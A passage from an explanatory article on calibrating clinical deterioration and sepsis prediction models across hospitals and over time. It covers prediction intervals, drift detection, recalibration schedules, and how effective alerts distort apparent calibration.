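*Mixed model calibration* fits one regression to all the patients to estimate a shared curve and each hospital's departure from it. If a hospital has little data, the method pulls its curve toward the shared one, which usually makes the hospital's curve more accurate.

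In simulations with known true risks, the mixed model's average curve was the most accurate, and the two-stage method's was about as accurate when the hospitals had plenty of data. A curve fitted to the combined data without accounting for hospital was considerably less accurate. Barreñada and colleagues recommend the two-stage method with splines for the average curve and the range around it, and the mixed model for individual hospitals' curves.

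These results may not carry over to ward alarms, because 30% of the simulated patients had the event. The two-stage method also starts at a predicted risk of 1% by default. On the example ward, that would leave out the low group, which has 80% of the patient-days. To include that group, an analyst would need to add points below 1%.

### The average hospital and the next one

A summary of many hospitals can answer two questions, and they need different intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely the study has measured calibration at the average hospital. A prediction interval shows where calibration is likely to fall at a hospital outside the study. For the calibration intercept, the formulas are:

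confidence interval = *m* ± *c* × *SE*

prediction interval = *m* ± *c* × √(*SE*² + *τ*²)

Here *m* is the average intercept, *SE* is its standard error, *τ* is the standard deviation of the true intercepts between hospitals, and *c* is about 2. As a study adds hospitals, *SE* shrinks toward zero, but *τ* does not, because it describes how much hospitals really differ.

Suppose a model's average intercept is 0.2 and the standard deviation between hospitals is 0.5. To keep the example simple, assume the researchers know each hospital's intercept exactly. This is the real risk of a patient with a predicted risk of 10%:

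| Hospitals in the study | 95% confidence interval, average hospital | 95% prediction interval, next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% to 16% | 4% to 31% |
| 100 | 11% to 13% | 5% to 27% |

A paper that reported only the confidence interval for 100 hospitals would make the model look nearly perfect. A hospital about to install the model needs the prediction interval, which shows that the actual risk there could be anywhere from half to almost three times the predicted risk.

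Real intervals can be even wider. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled O:E ratio was 0.65, so the model over-predicted deaths on average, but the prediction interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The next hospital could have anywhere from less than a quarter to nearly twice the predicted number of deaths, so it would not know in advance whether to raise or lower the predictions. The interval for the slope was 0.34 to 0.66, entirely below 1, so the hospital could be fairly sure that the predictions would be too extreme.

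A prediction interval is an estimate and can be wrong. In simulations by Barreñada and colleagues, intervals from the two-stage method contained the true value close to 95% of the time when each hospital had 200 events and differences between hospitals were small. The intervals were much less reliable at the ends of the curve, where there were few patients. With only 20 events per hospital, adding more hospitals made them less reliable.

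### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever "validated", though developers often use the word after a model does well at one outside hospital. A test shows how a model performed on particular patients, with particular measurement methods, during a particular period. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time, so we should expect performance to vary. One good result can't establish that the model will do well at the next hospital.

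Van Calster and colleagues object to the standards researchers use. Some call a model successful if its AUROC is above 0.7 or 0.8, but these cut-offs have no scientific basis and ignore calibration. Some journals require every new model to come with an external validation, which Van Calster and colleagues think may encourage developers to report whichever single test went well.

Taken literally, the argument would apply to findings in any field, because no finite number of tests can guarantee a result elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from tens of varied, recent settings would be important and reassuring. In practice, a range should replace the yes-or-no label. A model with a narrow prediction interval from 50 hospitals deserves far more trust than one with a single good test, even though neither is "validated" in their sense.

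Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 355 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 tested the model at a hospital that had not supplied training data, and about four fifths of those relied on one or both of the same two American databases. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in these external tests. Nearly all 39 studies reported AUROC, and the next most common measures were sensitivity and specificity. None of the measures the review lists as common assesses calibration.

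A small drop in AUROC can be misleading. Rockenschaub and colleagues mention a 2019 sepsis prediction contest in which the AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions on the contest's measure of usefulness, which rewarded timely warnings.

### What training on many hospitals changes

Training on several hospitals makes a model less dependent on the practices of any one of them, and it usually provides more data. When Singh and colleagues combined hospitals into four regions, then trained in one region and tested in another, the median slope rose from 0.85 to 0.97. This probably exaggerates the benefit of using several hospitals, because the regional models trained on 5,000 stays instead of 1,631, which would reduce overfitting even at a single hospital. The researchers also combined the test hospitals, so opposite errors could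 cancel out.

Differences between patient groups shrank less. Singh and colleagues calculated one calibration slope for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients combined and another for all other patients. The median gap between the two slopes was 0.16 when models moved between hospitals and 0.10 when they moved between regions. Some of each gap is due to chance, because some hospitals had very few patients in the first group.

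Training a model on more hospitals also provides no information about which kind of hospital will use it next. If intercepts vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model trained on a thousand hospitals could be right for the average one, but its predicted odds at a typical new hospital might still be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. ADNEX was developed with data from many centers and accounts for hospital type, but it still under-predicted risk in the data that Barreñada and colleagues used.

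Developers with data from several hospitals can measure how much calibration varies between them before releasing a model. They train on all the hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for every hospital, as Smit and colleagues did in one of their analyses. The spread of the results gives later users an idea of what to expect, though only a rough one with six hospitals.

Training a model locally may not prevent miscalibration, as the second Epic sepsis model shows. Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits, and the scores were still far too high to read as percentages. "Local" also meant nine hospitals, where the rate of Sepsis-3 ranged from 0.9% of visits at the smallest, rural-type hospitals to 3.9% at the academic centers. A model whose predictions match the average rate for the whole group could still be miscalibrated at both kinds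 of hospital.

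## How calibration changes over time at one hospital

Even a model that a hospital has calibrated to its own patients can become miscalibrated within a year or two, and the hospital can easily miss this if it monitors only the AUROC.

### Why the AUROC can stay still

Suppose the example ward starts with a correct model, and then a better treatment halves every patient's odds of deteriorating. The model's inputs don't include the treatment, so its predictions stay the same.

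| Group | Patient-days | Predicted risk | New true risk | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 40 | 20 |
| Moderate | 1,500 | 4% | 2.0% | 60 | 31 |
| High | 400 | 15% | 8.1% | 60 | 32 |
| Very high | 100 | 40% | 25% | 40 | 25 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 1.1% | 200 | 108 |

The O:E ratio is now 0.54 and the calibration intercept is −0.69, so the model over-predicts risk. But the groups' risk ranking is unchanged, and the AUROC rises only from 0.84 to 0.85.

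The ward still gets 500 alerts at its 10% threshold, but 400 of them are for patients whose real risk is now 8.1%. With those alerts, the alarm's net benefit is equivalent to 8 true alerts per 10,000 patient-days. A recalibrated model would not send them, which would raise the net benefit to 17.

Drift occurs when the risk changes for patients with the same inputs as before. A change in the event rate does not always cause drift, as the flu season example showed.

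### Nine years in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, showed this pattern in early work on US veterans' hospitals. They used admissions from 2003 to build seven regression and machine-learning models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, then tested each on the next nine years of admissions.

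All seven models kept their discrimination but came to over-predict risk. The over-prediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. It was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury. Changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury coincided with differences in calibration drift between the models.

Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, extended the comparison to death within 30 days of admission. The regressions again drifted more than the random forest and the neural network, except for a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which drifted about as little as the random forest.

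Flexible models may stay better calibrated over time because they fit the shape of each input's effect more closely. A regression that fits a straight line to a curved effect can be right on average for one mix of patients and wrong for another. But the random forest and the neural network drifted too, so flexible models still need monitoring.

### Two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined whether drift also affects decisions, using 189,775 cases from a community hospital in Nürtingen and 180,976 from a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital, corrected them with Platt scaling, and tested them on later years up to 2021.

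The AUROC did not change significantly between years for any of the six models. The calibration curves for delirium and sepsis shifted at the community hospital, moving away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks. At the heart center, only the sepsis curve shifted, and only slightly. The kidney-injury curves did not shift at either hospital.

Kidney injury was much more common than the other two conditions, so the researchers checked whether this explained the stability. They reduced the size of the kidney-injury data and, separately, its event rate, and still found no shift. They suspect the labels explain the difference. The kidney-injury labels came from fixed rules applied to laboratory values, whereas the delirium and sepsis labels came from the diagnosis codes that staff enter at discharge. If coding habits change, the recorded event rate can change even when patients' real risks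 do not.

Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest. The visible shifts in calibration at the community hospital were at predicted risks far above its thresholds of 2.4% for delirium and 2.7% for sepsis, so they would not have changed which patients needed an alert.

But the sepsis alarm at that hospital did change:

| Year | Sepsis rate | Stays with an alert | AUROC |
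|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the share of stays with an alert was 45% higher. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it is likely due to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. More patients crossed the 2.7% threshold without an increase in sepsis, which suggests that low risk predictions had also drifted upward. A shift of about one percentage point in that range is hard to see on an ordinary calibration plot.

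This change barely affects net benefit because the threshold is low. At 2.7%, the formula counts 36 false alerts as equal to one true alert, so 531 extra false alerts per 10,000 stays reduce net benefit only as much as losing 15 true alerts. If staff would accept only nine false alerts for each true one, the same increase would be equivalent to losing 59 true alerts, when only about 166 of the 10,000 patients have sepsis. The researchers chose the threshold to balance the share of sepsis cases missed against the share of other patients flagged, so it does not reflect how many false alerts staff would tolerate.

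The comparison also left out the harm done when a hospital's event rate changes and its model doesn't. To make the decision curves comparable, the researchers added cases to the years with lower event rates until every year had the same rate. The models also ranked patients unusually well, partly because the researchers tested them on the full record at discharge, and miscalibration does less harm when the ranking is good. The study shows that some drift is harmless, but a ward alarm with an AUROC of 0.83 can tolerate less miscalibration.

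### Larger drift in recent studies

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months each at a large healthcare organization that was already using them. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. One model predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and another predicts sepsis within 6 to 12 hours.

| Model and period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Intercept |
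|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration, before launch | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Deterioration, first six months | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| Deterioration, later | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| Sepsis, before launch | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sepsis, first six months | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| Sepsis, later | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

In both models, the calibration slope fell clearly in the first six months, while the AUROC dropped by only 0.01. The event rate for deterioration stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so it explains very little of the fall in slope. The fall was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, and had almost no association with changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs give the model less information about each patient, which would make its predictions too extreme and eventually weaken its ranking of patients by risk.

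Some of the decline may have been present from the first day rather than caused by drift. Across the four models, the slope had already dropped by 0.08 on average in the first three months. Live data are often less complete than the historical records used for validation, which could explain part of this early drop.

The meaning of the intercepts depends on whether Kopanitsa fixed the slope at 1. If the slope was fixed, the deterioration model's intercept of −0.36 means that it over-predicted risk on average. If the slope was free to vary, an intercept of −0.36 with a slope of 0.71 means that a patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 13%, so the model under-predicted that patient's risk.

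Models that predict hospital admission have also drifted. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) left one version of its model unchanged from 2019 to 2024. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799, and the study's measure of calibration error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. After 2022 the model increasingly under-predicted admission for children at higher predicted risk, whereas the drift in the veterans' hospitals was toward over-prediction. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also found substantial drift over six years at one Australian emergency department.

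### How a drift detector works

A hospital could redraw its calibration curve every few months and compare it with the old one. A drift detector does this continuously. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used one that works like this:

1. The software starts with a logistic calibration curve, which has an intercept *a* and a slope *b*.
2. Whenever a patient's outcome becomes known, the software moves *a* and *b* a small step toward values that would have fitted that outcome better.
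3. It records the error for that prediction, which is the gap between the predicted risk and the current curve.
4. An algorithm called Adwin, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and compares the older part with the newer part. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm.
5. Adwin drops the data from before the change and hands over the rest, which the hospital can use to update the model.

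In its simplest form, the second step is:

new *a* = *a* + *η* × (*y* − *q*)

new *b* = *b* + *η* × (*y* − *q*) × *L*

Here *q* is the risk on the current curve and *η* is the step size. As before, *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *L* is the log-odds of the predicted risk. With a step size of 0.01, a patient on the example ward with a predicted risk of 15% raises *a* by 0.0085 if she has the event and lowers it by 0.0015 if she doesn't. When the true risk is 15%, these steps cancel out over many patients. When the true risk has fallen to 8.1%, the downward steps outweigh the upward ones, and the curve falls until it matches the new risk.

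Large steps make the calibration curve jump after every event, while small steps make it slow to follow a real change. Davis and colleagues regulated the step size with Adam, a standard optimization method. They also set Adwin to respond only when errors grow, because an improvement in calibration doesn't require an alarm.

Researchers ran the detector on records of 1.7 million operations in US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and followed the models until 2023. After each alarm, a testing procedure chose whether to keep the model unchanged or apply one of three increasingly flexible corrections. The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three models needed a correction in 2014,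 the first year after training.

The updates kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated and returned the readmission model to its original calibration or better. But they also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity below its starting level. Sensitivity falls when a correction lowers predictions that were too high and the threshold stays the same, because fewer patients then reach the threshold.

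Monitoring all patients together disadvantages small groups. Women had only 9% of the operations, so the data from men largely determined when the detector raised an alarm and how the model was corrected. Updates to the pneumonia and readmission models improved calibration more for men than for women.

### Control charts

A control chart of observed minus expected events is simpler. The hospital adds 1 to a running total for every event and subtracts the predicted risk for every prediction. The total fluctuates around zero if the model is right on average and falls steadily if it over-predicts.

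Suppose the example ward has 1,000 patient-days a month. If the model is correct, the ward will average 20 events a month, and the count will usually be between 12 and 28. After the new treatment halves the odds of an event, the average falls to about 11. One month's count would then be below 12 only a little more than half the time, but three months of data would almost certainly be enough to detect the change.

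Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the odds fell by a fifth, the ward would have 16 or 17 events a month instead of 20, and it would need most of a year to be reasonably sure the odds had changed. That change would do little harm, because the high group's true risk would still be 12%, above the threshold.

Opposite errors cancel out in the chart, so it can't detect predictions that have become too extreme but are still right on average. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that counts observed and expected events separately for groups of patients with similar predicted risks. In the paper's simulations with ten groups, the test detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. To follow drift, a hospital restarts the counts each month or quarter so that years of good calibration don't hide a recent problem.

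Repeated testing also produces false alarms. When the researchers checked a calibrated model ten times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm was 21%. A stricter level of 0.5% for each check reduced it to 3%.

Either kind of chart is easier to explain to a hospital committee than Adwin. Adwin's main advantage is that it identifies which data came after the change, whereas with a chart an analyst has to judge by eye where the line bends.

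### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

Many hospitals would find it easiest to update the model on fixed dates. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, tested scheduled updates on simulated patients whose yearly event rate fell from 5% to 2% over five quarters. Without updates, the calibration intercept moved further from 0 each quarter, while the slope and the ranking hardly changed. Quarterly updates kept the intercept closer to 0 than a single update did. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* also found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies tested.

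When the event rate stayed constant, however, Tanner and colleagues found that every kind of update gave slightly worse calibration than leaving the model alone. The model needed no correction, so each update could only add chance error.

An update can also make calibration worse if conditions then reverse. In the same study, researchers used British health records to predict deaths from COVID-19. They recalibrated a model on data from August to October 2020, when few people were dying, and tested it on the following three months, which included the winter wave. The intercept was 3.16, so there were more than 20 times as many deaths as predicted. The original model, without updates, had an intercept of 0.56, so there were less than twice as many deaths as it predicted. A refitted model did much better than either, with an intercept of −0.04, but it did worse than the original in the next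 period.

Updating only after an alarm avoids needless changes. Over ten years, a quarterly schedule would have meant about 40 updates to each of the surgical models, compared with two to six after alarms from the detector. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) compared the two approaches and found that updates triggered by a shift in the data improved performance more than updates at fixed intervals. Its main result is a gain in AUROC during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about calibration.

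Very frequent updates seem to gain little. In the pediatric study, the average calibration error was 2.57 with weekly retraining and 2.73 with monthly retraining, a difference that was not significant. Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes*, point out that updating in batches can also make a patient's predicted risk jump on the day of the update although nothing about the patient has changed. They describe Bayesian methods that avoid these jumps by combining each new batch of data with the previous estimates and gradually giving old data less weight.

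For most hospitals, the best compromise seems to be to check calibration on a fixed schedule and update the model only when the error is large enough to matter. This ensures that someone reviews the model regularly without requiring them to change it each time.

### Late outcomes and few events

Analysts have to wait for outcomes before they can compare them with predictions. In Kopanitsa's study, the hospital usually knew about transfers to intensive care after 1 to 3 days, but confirming sepsis took 3 to 14 days. For models that rely on discharge codes, outcomes aren't available until the patient goes home and someone codes the stay. If an analyst measures calibration too early, a well-calibrated model will seem to over-predict because some events are still missing from the data.

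The small number of events is a bigger obstacle on most wards. A month's data on the example ward contains 20 events, which gives an interval of about ±0.47 for the calibration intercept. If the ward recalibrated a well-calibrated model every month, the new odds would be wrong by more than a quarter in roughly one month out of three. Staff would see predicted risks rise and fall for no clinical reason. A year's data would narrow the interval to about ±0.14, but the correction would lag well behind any real change.

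*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) addressed the same trade-off by using a sliding window of the latest 2,000 COVID-19 patients. A ward with few events should also estimate as few parameters as possible. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that updating only the intercept was more reliable than refitting the whole model when outcomes were scarce and the slope had stayed stable. They also warn that routine updating can add variability.

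A ward can use the alert threshold to decide how long to wait before correcting the model. On the example ward, the odds have to fall by about 37%, an intercept of −0.46, before the high group's risk drops below 10%. Three months of data would give an interval of about ±0.27, narrow enough to distinguish a change of that size from no change. Before correcting for a fall in events, the ward should ask whether the alerts are preventing them.

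A hospital can track missing inputs, late results and alert counts immediately, so they can prompt an earlier check than outcomes can, but they are harder to interpret. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic and which was then temporarily out of use. An alert count can't show whether such a rise comes from sicker patients or from predictions that are too high. The hospital needs more staff in the first case and lower predicted risks in the second.

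## What happens to calibration when alerts change outcomes

An early-warning alert is meant to prevent the event that the model predicts. If alerts succeed, fewer events follow high predictions, and a correct model begins to look like it over-predicts. Records from before launch measure how often patients had an event without alerts, which is different from how often they had one after launch, when staff were responding to alerts.

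### Three risks for one patient

A patient in the example ward's high group has three different risks of deteriorating within 24 hours:

- The risk under usual care is the chance of an event on a ward that does not have the alarm. Staff still make their rounds and treat some patients in time.
- The risk if the alert is ignored is the chance of an event when the alarm sounds and nobody does anything extra because of it. This is normally close to the risk under usual care, but it would be higher if nurses had come to rely on the alarm and checked patients less often.
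- The risk if the alert is acted on is the chance of an event when staff make the full response.

After launch, the ward observes a mixture of the last two. If staff act on a share *r* of alerts, without favoring sicker or healthier patients, then:

observed frequency = (1 − *r*) × risk if ignored + *r* × risk if acted on

Alerts need to be based on a patient's risk if the alert is ignored, because the threshold decides who gets the extra response. If they were based on the risk when staff act on the alert, some patients would fall below the threshold and miss the response because it works for them. Historical records usually give the risk under usual care, which is a good substitute as long as staff stay as watchful as they were when the records were made.

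Even a correct risk estimate is an incomplete guide to which patients an alert will help. A patient's benefit is the difference between the risk if clinicians ignore the alert and the risk if they act on it. A patient with a 40% risk that treatment can't reduce gains nothing from a visit, while a patient with an 8% risk and an easily treated infection may gain a lot.

### The recalibration loop

Suppose the example ward launches a correct model with a threshold of 10%. Staff respond to every alert, and the response halves the patient's risk.

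| Group | Patient-days | Predicted risk | Alert? | Events without alerts | Events with alerts | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 0.5% | No | 40 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 1,500 | 4% | No | 60 | 60 | 4% |
| High | 400 | 15% | Yes | 60 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Very high | 100 | 40% | Yes | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 500 alerts | 200 | 150 | 1.5% |

The alarm has prevented 50 events, but nearly every measure of the model's performance has worsened. The O:E ratio is 0.75, the calibration intercept is −0.33, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.84 to 0.79. An event follows 50 of the 500 alerts, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 20% to 10%. This equals the alert threshold, so the net benefit calculated from these records is zero. A committee that judged the alarm by its decision curve could reasonably decide to switch it off, which would be a mistake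 because the alarm is preventing events.

It could also recalibrate the model. A new intercept would lower the high group's predicted risk to about 11%, which would keep the group's alerts but wrongly lower the predictions for the low and moderate groups. Logistic recalibration, with a slope of 0.79, would lower the high group's predicted risk to 9.0%, and isotonic regression would lower it to 7.5%, the event frequency in the records. Both would move the group below the alert threshold.

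Here is what happens to the high group if the ward uses isotonic regression and repeats the exercise:

| Period | Predicted risk | Alerts? | Events in 400 patient-days | Result of a calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 15% | No | 60 | Correct |
| After launch | 15% | Yes | 30 | Over-prediction |
| After the first recalibration | 7.5% | No | 60 | Under-prediction |
| After the second recalibration | 15% | Yes | 30 | Over-prediction |

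The first recalibration stops the group's alerts, and its events rise from 30 back to 60. The model now predicts a 7.5% risk for patients whose risk is 15%, so the recalibration has caused the under-prediction that a hospital most wants to avoid. The next check detects the error and restores the alerts, and the cycle starts again.

No prediction can match the outcomes in this group. If the model predicts 10% or more, staff respond and 7.5% of patients have an event. If it predicts less than 10%, staff don't respond and 15% have one. If software updated the model continuously, the group's predicted risk would probably hover around the threshold. Alerts would then be on about two thirds of the time, and there would be about 40 events, compared with 30 if alerts were always on.

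The very high group keeps its alerts, because 20% is still above the threshold. In general, if the response reduces risk by a fraction *e* and the hospital recalibrates exactly to the new outcomes, the patients who lose their alerts are those whose risk without a response lies between the threshold *t* and *t*/(1 − *e*). This range widens as the response becomes more effective, so more patients lose the response. With a threshold of 10%, halving the risk affects everyone between 10% and 20%, while lowering it by a tenth affects only those between 10% and 11.1%.

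A new model trained on the ward's records from after launch would have the same problem. It would estimate a 7.5% risk for patients like those in the high group, and if the hospital replaced the old alarm with it, alerts for those patients would stop.

### Models that harm patients and still rank them well

On the example ward, a helpful alarm appears to perform poorly. Conversely, a harmful model can appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can keep or even improve its AUROC after deployment. The paper's theorem on calibration implies that a harmful model cannot also stay calibrated, although people sometimes take the AUROC result to mean that it can.

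In one example, a medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the therapy for those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it. The center therefore treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

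In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. When the center follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUROC rises to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

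In the deliberately simple formal setting, the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic each have two possible values. Before deployment, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterward, they treat patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups defined by the characteristic. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

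Under these conditions, if the treatment helps both groups and doctors give it to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC cannot fall. Whether the model did harm depends on what doctors did before it was deployed. If they used to treat everyone, patients with a poor predicted outcome have lost a useful treatment. In numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

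A ward alarm directs treatment to patients who are predicted to do badly. If no patients received that treatment before the alarm was introduced, the results reverse, and a falling AUROC means the alarm helped. Harmful self-fulfilling predictions are less likely on a ward because a visit from a response team seldom makes a patient worse. They could still occur if doctors read a high predicted risk of death as a reason to stop active treatment. van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a real case in which doctors use a prognostic score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

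The theorem on calibration states that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterward only if, in each group, either treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. The proof, which van Amsterdam and colleagues set out in the 2023 version of the paper, goes roughly like this:

1. The model was calibrated on the old records, so each group's prediction equals its event frequency under the old treatment policy.
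2. If the model is still calibrated, the same prediction also equals the group's frequency under the new policy, so the frequency has not changed.
3. The change in frequency equals the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment.
4. If that product is zero, at least one of its two parts must be zero.

A model that stays calibrated after deployment has therefore not changed outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed harm that was not visible in the AUROC, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. In this simple setting, the gap between predicted and actual outcomes after deployment is the effect of using the model.

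The first of two gaps in the theorem that matter in practice is that it covers only models that were calibrated before deployment. Suppose the radiotherapy model had wrongly predicted 20% survival for fast-growing tumors when 40% of those patients survived with treatment. Doctors would have withheld treatment, and 20% of the patients would have survived. The prediction would have matched the outcomes exactly at the first check after launch, so only a check before launch could have caught the error.

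The second gap comes from using only two groups. Real models give the same predicted risk to many kinds of patient, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a response lowered the risk from 15% to 5% for half of the high group and raised it from 15% to 25% for the other half, the observed frequency would still be 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with more detailed inputs to future work.

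They also criticize the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, whose guidance recommends monitoring models after deployment but focuses mostly on predictive performance. They would rather have hospitals monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

### How much alerts change outcomes

We assumed that the example ward's response halves risk. Real effects vary, and most studies measure deaths over a whole hospital stay or a month rather than events within 24 hours.

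The RWJBarnabas Health study of rapid response alerts mentioned earlier, published by Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, covered 23,132 high-risk patients. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the program began, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The odds of dying in hospital fell by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. If a model had been well calibrated for these deaths before the program, its calibration intercept would have fallen to about −0.20, and a predicted risk of 10% would have corresponded to a real risk of just over 8%.

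The unadjusted death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds, so differences between the patients in the two periods probably explain part of the drop. Which part of the program saved lives matters little for calibration, since all of them lower the observed frequency. But if some of the fall in mortality would have happened without the program, the hospitals would be right to recalibrate for that part.

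The rise in calls shows that the direction of the apparent error can depend on how the event is defined. If a model counts calls as events, as the Epic index at Stanford does, and alerts prompt more calls, the model can seem to under-predict even as fewer patients die. Raising its predictions to match the number of calls would produce more alerts and then more calls.

Gallo and colleagues found that the alert program at Stanford reduced the combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. They studied 9,938 patients on four internal medicine units from January 2021 to November 2022, using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores were just below the alert threshold with those just above it. These patients should be at nearly the same risk, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably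 due to the alert.

This estimate applies to patients near the threshold, who are also the ones the recalibration loop affects. A calibration curve from a hospital with an effective alarm should show the same sudden drop. If the threshold is 10% and the response halves risk, patients with a predicted risk just under 10% have an event nearly 10% of the time, and those just over it about 5%. A smoother would blur the drop, and isotonic regression would give patients on both sides of the threshold the same corrected risk because its curve cannot fall. An analyst should draw separate curves for patients who got alerts and patients who did not.

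Another study, by Escobar and colleagues, compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals where the system was running with those who reached it at hospitals where it was not yet live. HealthDay reports that the study included 43,949 hospital stays, 15,487 of them with the system running. The risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower when the system was running. If the same effect applied to events on the example ward, the high group's frequency would be 12.6%. After exact recalibration, the high group would still trigger alerts, but patients with a risk between 10% and 11.9% no longer would.

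A randomized trial is the best way to measure whether alerts change outcomes. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of CONCERN, a model that predicts deterioration from how nurses document their patients, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units that received the model's warnings and 0.95% in the others. NEJM Journal Watch notes that systems based on vital signs and laboratory tests have had mixed results, so a hospital can't assume that its own alerts are preventing events. If its model seems to over-predict after launch, the alerts may be working, or calibration may have drifted for other reasons.

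### Recovering the risk without alerts

**Silent runs.** In a silent run, staff don't see the predictions, so the model can't influence outcomes and the observed frequency is the risk under usual care. If the ward already uses NEWS2, usual care includes the response to NEWS2, and the results won't hold if the hospital later removes that score. A silent run also delays any benefit. On the example ward, 50 preventable events would occur during a silent run of 10,000 patient-days if responding to the model's alerts halves risk, though nobody knows before launch whether it will. A silent run ends at launch, so it can't detect later changes.

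A hospital can keep measuring the risk without alerts by withholding a random share of them. Because the choice is random, the patients whose alerts are withheld should resemble those whose alerts go through. If the example ward withheld one alert in ten, it would have 50 held-out patient-days, with 10 events instead of 5. The high group would contribute only 40 of those patient-days and 6 of the events, so the interval for its risk would be about 7% to 29%, too wide to distinguish 15% from 7.5%. Ten times as much data would narrow the interval to 12% to 19%, but the ward would fail to prevent about 50 events while collecting that data.

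Withholding alerts at random to keep a calibration curve accurate is easiest to defend while the benefit of the alerts is uncertain, and hard to justify once a trial has shown that they save lives. The hospital also has to randomize whole stays or whole units, because if it randomized individual alerts, the model could send another one 15 minutes after the first was withheld.

In the CONCERN trial, the model ran live in the control units without notifying clinicians, according to a copy of the trial's registry record on Syfrah. Such units show how often events follow each prediction when no alert goes out, and comparing them with the other units also measures the effect of the alerts. A hospital group that launches its alerts in stages can get similar data from the sites still waiting, without withholding alerts for longer than the launch requires. If the launch order isn't random, though,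 differences between the sites can distort the comparison.

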